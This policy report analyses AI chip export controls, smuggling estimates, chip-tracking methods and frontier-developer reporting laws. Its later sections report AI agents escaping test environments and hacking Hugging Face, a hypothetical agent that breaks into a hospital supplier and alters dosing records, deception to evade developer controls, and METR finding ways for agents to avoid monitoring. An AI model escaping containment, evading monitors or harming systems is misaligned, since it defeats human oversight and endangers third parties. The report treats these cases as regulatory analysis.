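The Chinese draft draws much the same distinction as BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014. Sending a model abroad counts as an export, but answering a foreigner's questions from a server in China does not. The United States has been moving away from that distinction, first by restricting foreigners' access to Anthropic's models in June and then by issuing the November rule on chips. Each government is controlling what it thinks the other side needs. American companies design the best chips, so Washington restricts computing power. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so Beijing wants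 a say in which of their methods leave the country.

The United States and China have also moved in opposite directions on model weights. BIS formally removed its unenforced control on the weights of some advanced closed models a month after China proposed its own restrictions on models. The American government can still try to stop a transfer by sending a letter to a single company, but its control list no longer has a general entry for model weights.

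A Chinese developer that wants to serve customers in Brazil from a data centre there could soon need permission from both China and the United States. The developer would need a Chinese licence to install a restricted model in the data centre, and the data centre would need an American licence to provide more computing power than that of about 760 H100s. Serving the same customers from China would require neither licence, provided the developer already had enough chips there. Together, the controls would give the developer a reason to keep both the model and the hardware in China, where American officials cannot inspect them.

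## Finding chips that have been diverted

Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to a buyer or country for which it has no licence. An export licence limits where a chip may go, but BIS has no routine way of knowing whether it stays there. According to Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China*, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told lawmakers of diversion, "It's happening. It's a fact." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, maintained in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and argued that servers weighing nearly two tons are easy to track. The evidence since then strongly supports Kessler.

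### Estimates of how many chips reached China

In October 2023 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, forecast that smugglers could move thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year into China. It considered tens or hundreds a year the most that would be tolerable. Its 2025 study, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

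The researchers reached that figure with a simulation that repeatedly drew random values for unknowns such as the number of front companies and the size of their orders. They modelled two routes. In one, shell companies bought small lots from resellers. In the other, real cloud companies serving as fronts bought large lots directly and sent part of them on. The researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock that sellers claimed to hold implied about 100,000 H100s, but the researchers called this data patchy and probably unreliable.

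Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a newer estimate of diverted chips, covering 2024 and 2025 together. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same combined speed), with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power, and more than six times the number of H100s a data centre would have needed to fall under the 2024 Senate bill, measured at 16-bit precision.

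Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, one based on exports and the other on sales in China. For the first, it added up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that figure to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the number of Chinese dealers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each one sells, then added an allowance for buyers who don't use a dealer. The median estimate was 530,000 with the first method and 700,000 with the second.

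The estimate depends most on the adjustment for undiscovered smuggling. Epoch AI assumed that about 25 per cent of diversion is discovered, with a range from 10 to 80 per cent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Moving from one end of that range to the other changes the estimate by a factor of eight.

The prosecution of people connected to the server maker Super Micro and the case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged total. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to Bloomberg, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, adds that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China. The gap could still have an innocent explanation, such as equipment in storage, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none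 of those chips reached China.

An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk reached a median of 452,000 H100-equivalents for the same two years. These estimates agree, but they are not fully independent, because the ChinaTalk analyst started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method. Customs records provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Countries' trade figures often disagree for harmless reasons, but rarely by a factor of six. A total in the hundreds of thousands therefore seems likely, and the 2023 forecast was much too low.

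### The prosecutions of 2025 and 2026

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, and two other men with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers to China. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips at roughly 80,000. According to the indictment, servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025 alone. One of the three men, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty on 8 October to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). Liaw denies the charges (Tom's Hardware, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*).

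The other cases are smaller. CNAS describes a Singaporean prosecution over $390 million of servers. Two entries in Epoch AI's list appear to match that case, and together they total about 15,600 H100s. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* covers a second federal case from March 2026, and Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports an arrest in California later that year.

| Case | Alleged quantity | Latest reported stage |
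|---|---|---|
| Super Micro defendants, United States | $2.5 billion, about 80,000 chips | One guilty plea; co-founder denies the charges |
| Three men in Singapore | $390 million, about 15,600 H100s | Fraud charges, February 2025 |
| Owner of a Californian technology company | Over $300 million | Arrest, autumn 2026 |
| "GPU partnership" scheme, United States | $170 million | Federal case, March 2026 |
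| Hao Global, United States | 1,776 H100s | Plea deal |

In most of these schemes, a middleman in a third country ordered the goods, the paperwork gave a false user or destination, and the goods then went to China, often through South-East Asia. Some buyers, however, are in the United States. A CBS News investigation in November 2026 found that American companies with Chinese owners had bought advanced chips and then leased or sold them to firms in South-East Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). The 2024 Senate bill would not have required sellers to check such customers.

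Prosecution is slow. The Super Micro scheme allegedly began around October 2023, almost two and a half years before the charges, which is long enough to train several generations of models. A conviction also does not bring the chips back, and selling them is legal in China. The main benefit of prosecution is deterrence, which is more likely to work on executives at American server makers, who have a great deal to lose, than on a dealer in Shenzhen who never leaves China.

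### What BIS has to work with

BIS enforces export controls on every sensitive product, from machine tools to aircraft parts. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the agency's funded positions grew from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024 and that it had no long-term workforce plan. CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, more than double what BIS spent on export enforcement in a year.

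In March 2025 the White House withheld $20 million, a tenth of the agency's budget, as Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* reported. Funding then rose from $191 million in fiscal 2025 to $235 million in 2026. The administration has requested $450 million for 2027, which would pay for 1,077 positions, including 290 more enforcement agents and 40 more export control officers abroad, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*.

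The overseas officers matter most for finding diverted chips, because they visit foreign buyers and check that the goods are where they should be. BIS has had about a dozen of them in recent years. Together with visiting agents, they have completed roughly a thousand checks a year across all products. Axios' *Tech group pushes back on Trump BIS budget cuts* (2025) cites reports of two inspection officers for all of China. If each of the 40 new officers made one visit a week, BIS could add about 2,000 visits a year. That is probably enough to reach every large foreign data centre with American AI chips, although the officers would also have to check other products.

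Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that fines would cover the cost of the new agents, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). This is plausible when the violators are large American companies that can pay, but a shell company has usually disappeared by the time BIS finds it. Enforcement also depends on honest exporters understanding the rules, and CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that government training for companies has slowed while penalties have risen.

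Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, doubt that even $450 million would close the gap. They propose letting private auditors accredited by BIS do much of the checking. BIS does not yet accredit such auditors. If it did, it would have to choose the auditor for each company, because auditors chosen by the companies would compete to be lenient.

### A register of chips by serial number

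Inspectors can tell that a chip is missing only if they know where it should be. BIS receives licence applications and export filings, but these record shipments over time, not what a data centre holds today. Only data centres that BIS has approved in advance as "validated end users" must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

Avellar and Grunewald propose a central register that lists each chip's serial number and owner. CNAS would build it from mandatory notices to BIS of every export, reexport and change of ownership. Resale is the weak point, because a few large distributors supply many more small resellers around the world, and a foreign reseller may never report a sale. BIS could hold the last registered owner responsible for the chip until someone reports a transfer, as many countries do with cars.

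A register cannot detect a false entry, but it can help inspectors spot suspicious claims. An owner who cannot produce a chip might claim that it broke. At one American computing centre, staff replaced about 0.45 per cent of A100s and H100s a year. At that rate, an owner of 10,000 chips would have about 45 failures a year, so a claim of 500 would justify a visit. The register would also have exposed a gap like Megaspeed's without a journalist's investigation.

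### Inspecting a random sample

Inspectors do not need to look at every chip. If a share *m* of the chips is missing and inspectors ask to see *n* chips chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them is missing is:

P = 1 − (1 − m)^n

For example, if 5 per cent of the chips are missing, each chip the inspectors ask to see has a 95 per cent chance of being in place. The chance that all 30 chips in a sample are in place is 0.95^30, or about 21 per cent, so the inspectors have about a 79 per cent chance of finding that at least one is missing.

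| Share of chips missing | 10 chips checked | 30 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 20% | 89% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A random sample of 100 chips is nearly as informative about a data centre with 100,000 chips as about one with 5,000, so sampling suits an agency with few staff. At a company missing 37 per cent of its chips, the share that the Megaspeed figures imply, ten random requests would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip.

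The formula holds only if the owner cannot prepare for the sample and inspectors recognise a fake. The Super Micro indictment suggests that either condition may not hold, since it describes non-working replicas that stood in for servers already in China. If half of all replicas passed inspection, a sample of 100 from a site missing 5 per cent would reveal the problem 92 per cent of the time instead of 99. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that the equipment works. The strongest test is to have a running chip prove its identity with the secret cryptographic key its maker stored in it.

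Visits abroad are expensive, so the two authors also suggest asking owners to send selected chips to an American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. A chip in China would probably not arrive in time. With a complete register, BIS could draw 300 serial numbers from all the controlled chips abroad. If 1 per cent of those chips had disappeared, about three of the 300 would fail to arrive, and investigators could trace each one to an owner. Embassies would need secure storage and trained staff. Customers in the middle of a long training run would not welcome the interruption, but BIS could lend them a replacement chip.

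Video inspections cost less, but an owner could now fake a convincing video in real time. An auditor can make this harder by giving staff unpredictable instructions, such as opening a particular rack. Every kind of inspection will miss chips that were never registered, because auditors sample from the register. The International Atomic Energy Agency had a similar problem in Iraq, where its inspectors concentrated on declared facilities and missed a secret nuclear weapons programme.

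### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip that is running and connected to a network can provide evidence of its own location. A "landmark" server at a known place sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with its secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. The chip's greatest possible distance is the signal's speed multiplied by half the round-trip time. For a reply after 10 milliseconds:

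- at the speed of light: 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km
- in optical fibre, where light travels about a third more slowly: 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

Routers and indirect cables add delay, so the chip is usually much closer than this. Delay can't make a chip seem closer than it is, so that can happen only if somebody else has the chip's key or has tampered with the server. The 1,500-kilometre limit is the cautious one because radio links and some newer fibres carry signals at nearly the full speed of light. As *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains, measurements from several servers narrow the area further.

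To enforce a ban on shipments to China, BIS only needs to know that a chip is outside China. Singapore is about 2,000 kilometres from the nearest part of China with any data centres, so a chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be in China. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometres from the border, so a chip would have to reply to a server there in less than a millisecond. That is feasible within one city with good connections but difficult elsewhere in Vietnam, so countries close to China need several servers each.

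A slow reply does not prove that a chip has been diverted, because the chip may have a poor connection. The rule would therefore have to require the owner to arrange a fast reply or accept an inspection. A missing reply is also ambiguous, because the chip may be broken, in a warehouse or being smuggled. The method cannot follow chips in transit, which is when many of them disappear. For that stage, CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes certified distributors, approved shipping firms and digital waybills.

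The cost is low. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gave a timeline of two to four years for the technique, but researchers have already built a simple version for the H100 and Nvidia has deployed its own.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own software

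The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill from May 2025, would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a mechanism for checking whether somebody has diverted them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. In November, negotiators were considering adding it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, and they expected to release the final text in December.

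The committee's version gives the Commerce Secretary up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, so it might not apply until the end of 2027. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), it also leaves the mechanism open, and inspections, company statements and location signals could all qualify. A company's own statement that its chips are in place would add almost nothing to today's paperwork. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text asks for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be random. If an owner knows when an audit will take place, it can prepare.

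The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, says that Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this."

Nvidia's actions have since settled most of that argument. It first offered its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, as an option. On 30 November 2026 it announced that newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", would have to use it if they were outside the United States (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia also created a compliance chief post, reporting to Huang and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). By then Huang had returned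 after an 11-day resignation and was about to face questions in Congress about export controls and other matters.

The software combines signal delay with technical data from the servers and covers more than 100,000 processors, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*. Even if all of these were B200s, they would be only about 1 per cent of the world's AI computing power. The requirement also leaves out American companies, including the Chinese-owned ones in the CBS investigation. Nvidia would be checking customers it profits from, so BIS should at least have access to the raw measurements, and preferably have its own landmark servers.

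### Security flaws, customer trust and remote disabling

Any extra function on a chip gives attackers another target. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that security features built into chips pose unsolved technical problems, and that insecure chips may need replacing. That warning concerns a much more ambitious scheme, in which chips would keep records of the work they do and a hostile state would try to falsify those records. A location check needs only a signed reply to a random number. It still depends on the chip keeping its key secret, and a government with a good laboratory might extract some keys. Extracting them from 50,000 chips would be far harder, and the landmark servers could look for replies signed with the same key from two places.

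Customers may also worry about what else the software sends. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and shutdown functions in the H20, and the company replied that its chips contained neither back doors nor "kill switches". Chip makers fear that foreign buyers will turn to suppliers with no ties to Washington. But Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026) reports that three companies that sell location technology told Congress in a letter that they expect better verification to speed up export approvals and increase sales. These companies would profit from the bill, but their argument has become stronger since November, when Malaysia and four other countries joined the countries that need a licence. A Malaysian buyer who can prove where its chips are has a better case for quick approval. Publishing the software's code would let that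 buyer check that it reports only location.

Remote disabling is a separate function, and the act's central clause requires only a way to verify diversion. Disabling would make a stolen chip useless, whereas a location check only reveals the theft, but the drawbacks outweigh this benefit. A flaw or a stolen password could shut down every protected data centre at once, including ones that hospitals and banks rely on, and no foreign government would want its computing to depend on an American official's decision. BIS can instead punish an owner whose chips are missing by stopping further shipments, and Nvidia can withdraw technical support.

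### How much diversion each measure could detect

Nobody has tested these measures against real smugglers on a large scale, so any estimate of the detection rate relies on judgement. Epoch AI's guess of 25 per cent is a reasonable starting point for how much journalists and investigators find today.

| Measure | Plausible detection rate | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Register alone | Slightly above today's 25% | Careful false entries and unreported resales |
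| Register with random inspections | About 60% of diverting sites within three years | Unregistered chips and very good replicas |
| Location checks on new chips | 80% or more of chips that reach China, within months | Older chips without the software |

The rate for inspections assumes that BIS visits a quarter of large sites each year, chosen at random. A site that is diverting chips would have a 58 per cent chance of at least one visit in three years. During a visit, checking a sample of 100 chips would almost certainly reveal a shortage of 5 per cent or more. Visiting suspicious sites more often would raise the rate. A smuggler who sells all the chips and closes the company within six months would usually avoid a visit, but would leave a list of serial numbers without an owner.

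The estimate for location checks assumes that BIS requires every new chip to prove its location and investigates those that stop responding. Without the investigations, the rate would be close to zero, because a smuggler would keep the chips offline. The checks also would not recover the hundreds of thousands of chips that have probably reached China already. Those chips lose value as newer ones appear, so starting the checks soon matters more than perfecting the technology first.

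A chip in an approved Malaysian data centre would pass a location check even if the operator secretly rented it to a laboratory in Beijing. BIS would still need the operator's customer records to enforce the November rule on remote access.

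## What developers must report

The regulator has to ask the developer what a model can do, how well it is protected and what has gone wrong with it, because checks on chips and customers reveal little about this. Recent laws and bills require up to seven things: notice of training runs, test results on dangerous capabilities, measures to protect the model's weights, a safety framework, a report at release, reports of incidents, and assessments of the risks from models used inside the company. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, four measures, including a safety framework, appear repeatedly in American and international rules.

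### The first federal designs

Under the 2024 Senate bill, all reports would have gone to the new office in the Commerce Department and none to the public. Developers would have reported how they followed federal standards for red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model produce dangerous output. They would also have reported how they followed the cybersecurity standards that the government's security agencies wrote or chose for model weights. The office could have set up ways to verify the cybersecurity reports, but the bill gave it no similar express power over the red-teaming reports. Before release, a developer would have sent written notice and the results of the government's evaluation. Chip sellers and cloud companies would have reported whether they followed the standards for customer checks.

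The bill left the timelines for all of this to later regulations. It would not have required developers to report incidents, such as the theft of model weights. It also would not have required notice of a training run, so the office might not have learned of a new model until the developer wanted to release it.

Three months earlier, in September 2024, BIS had proposed a rule with a firmer timetable. The rule would have covered development activities, cybersecurity and red-teaming results, Insurance Journal reported. A company would have had to notify BIS every quarter if it was training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. BIS would then have sent questions to be answered within 30 days. After its last such activity, the company would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report. BIS expected the rule to affect no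 more than 15 companies and had already run a pilot survey of developers.

This design suited a field that changes every few months, because BIS could have revised its questions without writing a new rule. Officials would also have heard about most large training runs before they began. But the proposal depended on Biden's executive order and lapsed when Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Since then, no federal rule has required developers to tell the government about a training run.

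### The rules in force and the FRONTIER Act

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois act take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's law originally differed substantially from California's, but an amendment signed in March 2026 aligned the two, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The Illinois act also requires independent audits.

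In the European Union, the duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice, drafted by outside experts, sets out how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that has not signed must show the Commission in some other way that it complies.

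| Report | California, SB 53 | European Union | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | None | To the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations, or of knowing that the model will | None, but large developers register every year |
| Safety framework, including protection of weights | Large developers publish it | To the AI Office; public summary where necessary | Large developers publish it |
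| Release report, including test results | Published by the day of release | To the AI Office by the day of release; public summary where necessary | Published by the day of release |
| Risks from internal use | Confidential summary every three months | Part of the framework and release report | Confidential summary every three months |
| Incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 2 to 15 days | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger |

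The European column combines the AI Act with the code.

#### Training runs

Developers plan their largest runs months ahead, so the European notice can arrive before training starts. The Commission must also publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk.

The FRONTIER Act would create a register of companies rather than models. The text on Representative Trahan's website bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model unless it has filed a statement with the Under Secretary. The statement would list the company's offices, contacts and owners, down to a 5 per cent stake if the company is private. Officials would not learn from it what the company was training.

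#### Safety frameworks and the protection of weights

A safety framework is a developer's written plan for catastrophic risk. It covers which capabilities the developer considers dangerous, how the developer tests for them, what it does when a model has them, how it protects the weights and who is responsible. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish its framework, follow it, review it every year and explain any material change within 30 days. Developers can now face a penalty for breaking safety promises that were previously voluntary.

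SB 53 sets no minimum standard for those promises. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. The FRONTIER Act would have the Under Secretary set minimum requirements, which may be its most valuable addition to California's approach.

Neither law requires a separate report on the security of weights. The developer describes its security measures in the framework and can remove sensitive details from the public version. The 2024 Senate bill was stronger than SB 53 on this point because security agencies would have decided what counted as adequate protection.

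#### Release reports and test results

Every frontier developer in California must publish a report when it releases a new model. Smaller companies must include basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results and say how far they used outside evaluators.

Each company chooses its own tests, so readers cannot easily compare one model with another. The Senate bill would have avoided this by having every developer run the same government evaluation, but the results would have stayed confidential. Developers report more under the European code than under the California law, including why they consider the remaining risk acceptable, but only the AI Office receives the full report.

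The FRONTIER Act extends the risk section of the release report to all frontier developers. However, that section covers only assessments a company made under its safety framework. Smaller developers don't need a framework, so they could apparently leave the section blank.

#### Internal use

SB 53 also covers models that a developer uses internally without releasing them. According to Sidley, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from this use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer gives the agency another reasonable schedule.

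The FRONTIER Act imposes nearly the same duty, with reports going to the Under Secretary. The European code covers a model's whole life, including its development, but the AI Act's duties apply to companies that put models on the EU market. A developer could therefore argue that a model it never intends to offer there is exempt.

### Which incidents count

SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

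- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

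California does not require developers to report the theft of a frontier model's weights unless somebody gets hurt. This is strange, because a regulator would want to know about the theft while there was still time to prevent harm.

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that none of these incidents triggered California's law and that OpenAI itself revealed the hack. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that state officials said the hack did not meet the reporting threshold.

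The FRONTIER Act drops the condition of death or injury for stolen weights and loss of control. Developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe it had happened. The Hugging Face hack would very probably have qualified, but the bill doesn't define "loss of control". The phrase could cover an agent that breaks into another company or one that deletes the wrong file, and large developers run so many agents that mistaken deletions must be common.

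In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that four years later, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report. To avoid the same uncertainty with AI, the Under Secretary should publish examples of reportable and non-reportable incidents before developers' duty to report begins.

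### One incident under two sets of rules

Suppose that Corvane, a fictional Californian company, has signed the European code and offers a frontier model in the United States and Europe. On Monday 1 March 2027, its engineers find that an agent the company was running internally on the model has left its test environment, broken into the server of a hospital supplier in Dublin and copied files. On 5 March, they learn that the agent also changed a dosing record, which made a patient ill. Other records may be wrong too.

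| Date | California | European Union, under the code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | No report due, because nobody appears to be hurt | The five-day period for a serious cybersecurity breach begins |
| 6 March | Deadline to warn an authority if other patients are in imminent danger | First report due |
| 20 March | Report due at the Office of Emergency Services, 15 days after Corvane discovered the injury | Deadline for reporting the serious harm to health |
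| 3 April | Nothing due | Update due if the first report arrived on 6 March, then every four weeks |
| After Corvane resolves the incident | Nothing due | Final report within 60 days |

California's reporting duty begins with the patient's illness, or earlier if Corvane decides that the agent deceived its monitors in a way that materially raised the catastrophic risk. Corvane would make that judgement itself and would have reason to delay it. The FRONTIER Act would have required a report by 4 March, a day before anyone knew about the patient.

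The European timetable is better for the investigators. An early report can be short and partly wrong, because the developer has to correct it later. With a single deadline, the developer must either investigate quickly or send an incomplete account that no rule requires it to complete.

### The first year of California's law

The public has no official count of incident reports. California keeps individual reports confidential, and the Office of Emergency Services will start publishing anonymised summaries in 2027, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Even then, a low count would be hard to interpret, because the state's definition excludes most of the incidents that made news in 2026.

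SB 53 has produced safety frameworks that outsiders can compare with a company's behaviour. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had complied. Under SB 53, the alleged breach was a possible violation of state law rather than just a broken promise.

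The frameworks were poor when SB 53 took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The median score was 18 per cent. The criteria were demanding for a young industry. The law does little to raise the scores, because a developer can comply with it by following a weak framework.

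*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), says the law is meant to produce evidence for later policy. Companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and the government checks their claims, though so far the state has trusted those claims much more than it has verified them. The study calls the law a critical first step but says California must get enough information about serious incidents and build its capacity for outside evaluation.

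Bailey (2026), in *Regulating the Frontier*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, is more favourable. He compares the Californian, New York and Illinois laws and considers mandatory transparency the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The speed of change is a good reason not to fix technical methods in a statute, but it doesn't justify leaving the theft of model weights unreported.

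The Hugging Face hack has since led to demands that developers report more. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to models in training and testing. OpenAI's proposed definition covers conduct by a model that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information. This would have covered the hack but would still exclude an escape confined to OpenAI's own systems.

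California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had to find out what had happened by other means. His office opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, 2026). In November Bonta sued, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). Two days later the state published recommendations for wider incident reporting, baseline safety standards and mandatory independent testing (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Most of the recommendations would need new legislation.

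### Independent verification organisations

The FRONTIER Act would require all large developers to have a yearly audit of whether they followed their own frameworks. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to assess whether their frameworks and safeguards were good enough.

To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan with its tests, methods and staff qualifications, and the Under Secretary would have to find that the organisation was independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if a model the organisation had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the organisation had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This rule would give the organisation a strong reason to document any problems it finds.

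The developer would have to provide unredacted records and access to staff and systems, including those for internal models. The organisation would report at least every six months to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the developer could not edit the findings first. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would correct any problems, and the organisation would then have seven days to judge whether the plan was enough. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to inform the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

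Under the bill, the developer chooses and pays its verification organisation, which invites the same leniency as letting chip owners choose their auditors. The bill bans financial ties and result-dependent payments in the yearly audit, but leaves the rules on verification organisations' conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary. The Under Secretary should assign the organisation and collect its fee from the developer.

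The bill also makes verification organisations immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Without some protection, few would accept the work, since a single catastrophe could bankrupt them. But the immunity also covers ordinary carelessness, so they would have little reason to be diligent beyond the threat of losing their licence.

Their standard is also loose, because safeguards are acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expects its model to cure diseases could use this to justify almost any danger, and nobody can reliably estimate either the benefits or the risk.

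The duty would take effect one year after the office first licensed an organisation with capacity for new clients. Even if the office granted that licence on the day its 180-day deadline for the rules expired, the duty would not begin until about 18 months after enactment.

California has passed two laws on outside assessment, but neither requires developers to undergo it. SB 813 creates a voluntary class of verification organisations. An audit by one of them will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability if someone sues the developer, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. The state must publish its criteria for these organisations by May 2027. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029 and meet independence standards.

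The European code goes further than current American law by generally requiring signatories to have qualified outside evaluators test models with systemic risk. There are exceptions for a model similar to one already shown to be safe and for cases where the developer cannot find a suitable evaluator.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic was one of two developers that gave outsiders internal access before any American law required it. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. It compared them to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto the METR staff's reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

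In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

Outside access has already produced information that public reports lacked. In October, METR described a three-week test of the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents. METR and a researcher from another group found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring. In November, METR concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's AI progress was accelerating.

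Under these arrangements, Anthropic and OpenAI can end the access or let an agreement expire, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. METR works inside both companies, which suggests that few groups have the necessary skills. If Congress required verification now, the same small pool of people would have to staff the new organisations, the government office and the developers' own safety teams.

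### Trade secrets

Developers fear that reports will reveal their methods to competitors and the weaknesses of their safeguards to attackers. SB 53 therefore exempts incident reports and summaries of internal use from the state's public records law. Developers may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security if they describe and justify what they removed and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

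The FRONTIER Act allows similar redactions but requires developers to send the full version to the Under Secretary, who could also review whether a verification report redacts too much. However, its clauses conflict on the yearly audit. One gives the Under Secretary only a redacted report, while another requires the developer to send an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. The sponsors should amend the bill to give the Under Secretary the full audit report, because an official cannot judge a redaction without seeing the redacted text.

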